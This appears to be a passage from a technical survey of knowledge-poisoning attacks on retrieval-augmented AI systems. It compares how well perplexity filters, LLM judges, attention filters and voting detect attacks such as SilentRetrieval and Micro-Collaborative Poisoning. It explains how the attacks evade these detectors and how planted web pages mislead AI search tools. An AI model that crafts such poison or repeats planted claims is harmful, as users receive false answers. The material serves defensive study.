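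The table gives the share of poisoned passages that each detector caught. The "Optimised" column refers to the attack by Zhong and colleagues. The GASLITE attack optimises passages for retrieval while keeping the text fluent, but it has no separate means of steering the generator.

| Detector | Optimised | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 (GPT-2) | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
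| GPT-4 as a judge | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The paper gives no false-positive rates, but the rate for the perplexity filter can be estimated. The 95th percentile of perplexity for clean NQ passages was 48.6, so a threshold of 50 flags slightly under 5% of them. The filter caught 8.7% of the poisoned passages, which is little better than flagging passages at random at the same rate.

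This result follows partly from the attack's design, which rejects any draft that scores above 50 under GPT-2, the same model and threshold that the detector uses. The few passages that the detector caught had passed the attacker's check, and the paper attributes the difference to details such as how each program divides the text. Changing the detector's scoring model would hardly have helped, since 91.3% of the accepted passages also passed a threshold based on Llama 2.

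Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much either. When the attacker used a limit of 30, the poisoned passages had an average perplexity of 24.7, below the clean average of 28.4, and the attack still succeeded 49.2% of the time. A filter strict enough to catch these passages would also remove a large share of the clean corpus.

The detection rates of 31.6% and 34.2% for the last two detectors are hard to interpret without false-positive rates, because a detector can catch some poisoned passages and still do no better than random flagging, as DRS did on NQ. Also, the simplified RAGuard was trained on the optimised passages of Zhong and colleagues, which look nothing like SilentRetrieval's.

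Perplexity caught 78.6% of the passages in the PoisonedRAG column but none of the PoisonedRAG passages in Kumar and Sahaym's test, although both tests used GPT-2 on NQ questions. The passages in the column had an average perplexity of 413, so they were probably closer to the attack's white-box version, whose optimised text is barely coherent. A claim that a detector catches PoisonedRAG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which passages were tested.

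People did only slightly better than the perplexity filter. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 passages, 150 of each kind. They flagged 83.3% of the optimised passages, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of the clean ones. The difference between SilentRetrieval's passages and the clean ones could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064).

Having the generator answer from each passage separately and taking the most common answer worked better than trying to identify the poisoned passage. This defence cut attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten. One poisoned passage should always be outvoted if several clean passages contain the answer, so for many questions, evidently few clean passages contained it.

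The attack also depends on how the user words the question. About a third of the successful attacks failed when the researchers rephrased the question, most often because the poisoned passage was no longer retrieved. A defender could ask an important question in several ways and check whether the answer changes, though this takes extra searches. Answers can also change for reasons other than poisoning, so this check too would only flag cases for closer inspection.

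### Why a false update can look exactly like a true one

CorruptRAG and DenialRAG both imitate an honest correction, such as the new passage in the earlier example of the Sagrada Família's towers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passage of this kind is honest are

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{honest}\mid\text{text}]}{\Pr[\text{poison}\mid\text{text}]} = \frac{\Pr[\text{honest}]}{\Pr[\text{poison}]}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{text}\mid\text{honest}]}{\Pr[\text{text}\mid\text{poison}]}$$

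If the attacker writes what an honest editor would have written, the text is equally probable in both cases and the last fraction is 1, so reading the passage doesn't change the odds. A better detector wouldn't help, because there is no difference in the text for it to find.

Outside evidence can help a defender tell honest updates from poisoned ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two are equally common for this kind of question, and that within a week an independent newspaper repeats 80% of true updates but only 5% of false ones. If the defender finds such a report, the probability that the update is honest rises from 50% to 94%. If a week passes without one, it falls to 17%. During that week, however, the system has to give either an answer that may be false or one that may be out of date.

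The generator's own memory is also outside evidence, and it explains much of what InstructRAG and AstuteRAG achieve. *SilentRetrieval* found that its attack tended to fail on well-established constants such as the speed of light, where the model answered from memory. But memory can't help with facts that changed after training, so a defender who trusts it over the passages protects old facts better but loses true updates.

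### Claims spread over several documents

A passage that has to change the answer by itself must state the false claim fairly directly. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, a study from September 2026, spreads the attack across five documents per question. Each is a neutral paragraph of about 120 words, only about 24 of which serve the attack. One document emphasises details that make the false answer seem plausible, another treats the false answer as accepted background, and only one is meant to support it openly. None of the five mentions the correct answer.

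The researchers tested the attack with two recent open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They varied the retriever, the number of retrieved passages and the number of databases, for 108 configurations in all, and used regression to estimate the effect of each choice. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised attack success by 7.6 percentage points, because more of the planted documents could appear together. Adding a second, clean database lowered it by 8.4 points, but poisoning that database as well raised it by 11. Success was 8.8 points higher with gpt-oss-120b, which also declined to answer less often.

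The study uses its own scoring system to measure how visible the poison is. A sentence gets 45 points for containing the false answer and fewer for commands, appeals to authority and repeated keywords. By this measure, most of the planted text looked normal, and an earlier attack that states its claim directly looked far more suspicious. But the score can't serve as a detector, because it needs both the correct answer and the attacker's target answer. The low scores are also unsurprising, since the attack limits open statements of the claim, which the score weights most heavily.

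The researchers didn't run perplexity, embedding or attention filters on these documents. A perplexity filter would probably find little, because a language model wrote the documents as plain reference prose. The model answering the question would spread its attention over several passages, which is the case where the Attention-Variance Filter is weakest. Removing one passage at a time and asking again might not change the answer, since the others would still support it. A defender would have to remove pairs and triples, and five retrieved passages contain 20 of those.

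The most promising signal is how closely the injected passages resemble each other. All five are about the same length, come from the same model and include the main terms of the question. False alarms would be a problem, as they were for CoordGuard, because honest passages about the same subject also resemble each other.

### The attacks by signal

The table lists attacks roughly from most to least conspicuous. Rates are for retrieved poisoned passages, and the table includes false-positive rates where a source reports them or gives enough data to estimate them.

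| Attack | Most useful signal | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, BadRAG | Improbable wording | Perplexity caught all on HotpotQA (7% and 0% false positives), none on NQ |
| Embedded instruction | Command to a model, concentrated attention | Perplexity caught none on NQ; attention filter removed 94% of successful attacks and altered about 24% of clean sets |
| JamOracle | Resemblance, if there are several passages | Perplexity caught none on NQ; TrustRAG missed about 3% (7% false positives) |
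| Black-box PoisonedRAG | Copied question, resemblance | Search for the question caught all on NQ (2.5% false positives), but only 12% once the question was gone |
| Eyes-on-Me | Attention, text repeated across topics | Unknown for attention filters |
| DirtyRAG | Retrieval for unusually many questions | Claims robustness to standard defences |
| CorruptRAG | Copied question, conflict with other passages | Perplexity caught at most about 10% on NQ (0% false positives) |
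| DenialRAG | Explicit conflict with other passages | Each of five defences left some successful attacks |
| SilentRetrieval | Influence on the answer | Perplexity caught 8.7% (just under 5% false positives); people flagged 14.7% (7.3% false positives) |
| Micro-Collaborative Poisoning | Resemblance between passages | No test with a usable detector |

### Planted pages on the open web

AI search tools answer from web pages that anyone can publish. Some sites have human reviewers, but a page on the attacker's own website faces no such review. In a small test reported in *SilentRetrieval*, three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia examined 150 poisoned passages laid out as Wikipedia paragraphs. They judged that 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would probably survive a first review, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the optimised passages. Actual survival rates might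 be lower, because the volunteers lacked much of the information real reviewers use, such as the history of the account that made the edit.

Most of the detectors in this report would find little to flag in an ordinary planted page. For example, a small company might publish a page that calls its own product the best in a niche that nobody else has written about. The page is fluent and contains no command, and no other page contradicts it. An AI search tool that repeats the claim is relying on its only relevant source, as it should with an honest page on an obscure subject. Perplexity, embeddings and attention would all look normal.

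The useful evidence is who owns the site, how long it has existed, and whether any independent source supports the claim. A search tool can collect this evidence, or at least show the user that the answer comes from a single page by the company that sells the product. If the attacker puts the same text on many sites to create the appearance of support, a duplicate check can find the copies. News agencies also place the same text on many sites, so counting the copies as one source is better than deleting them.
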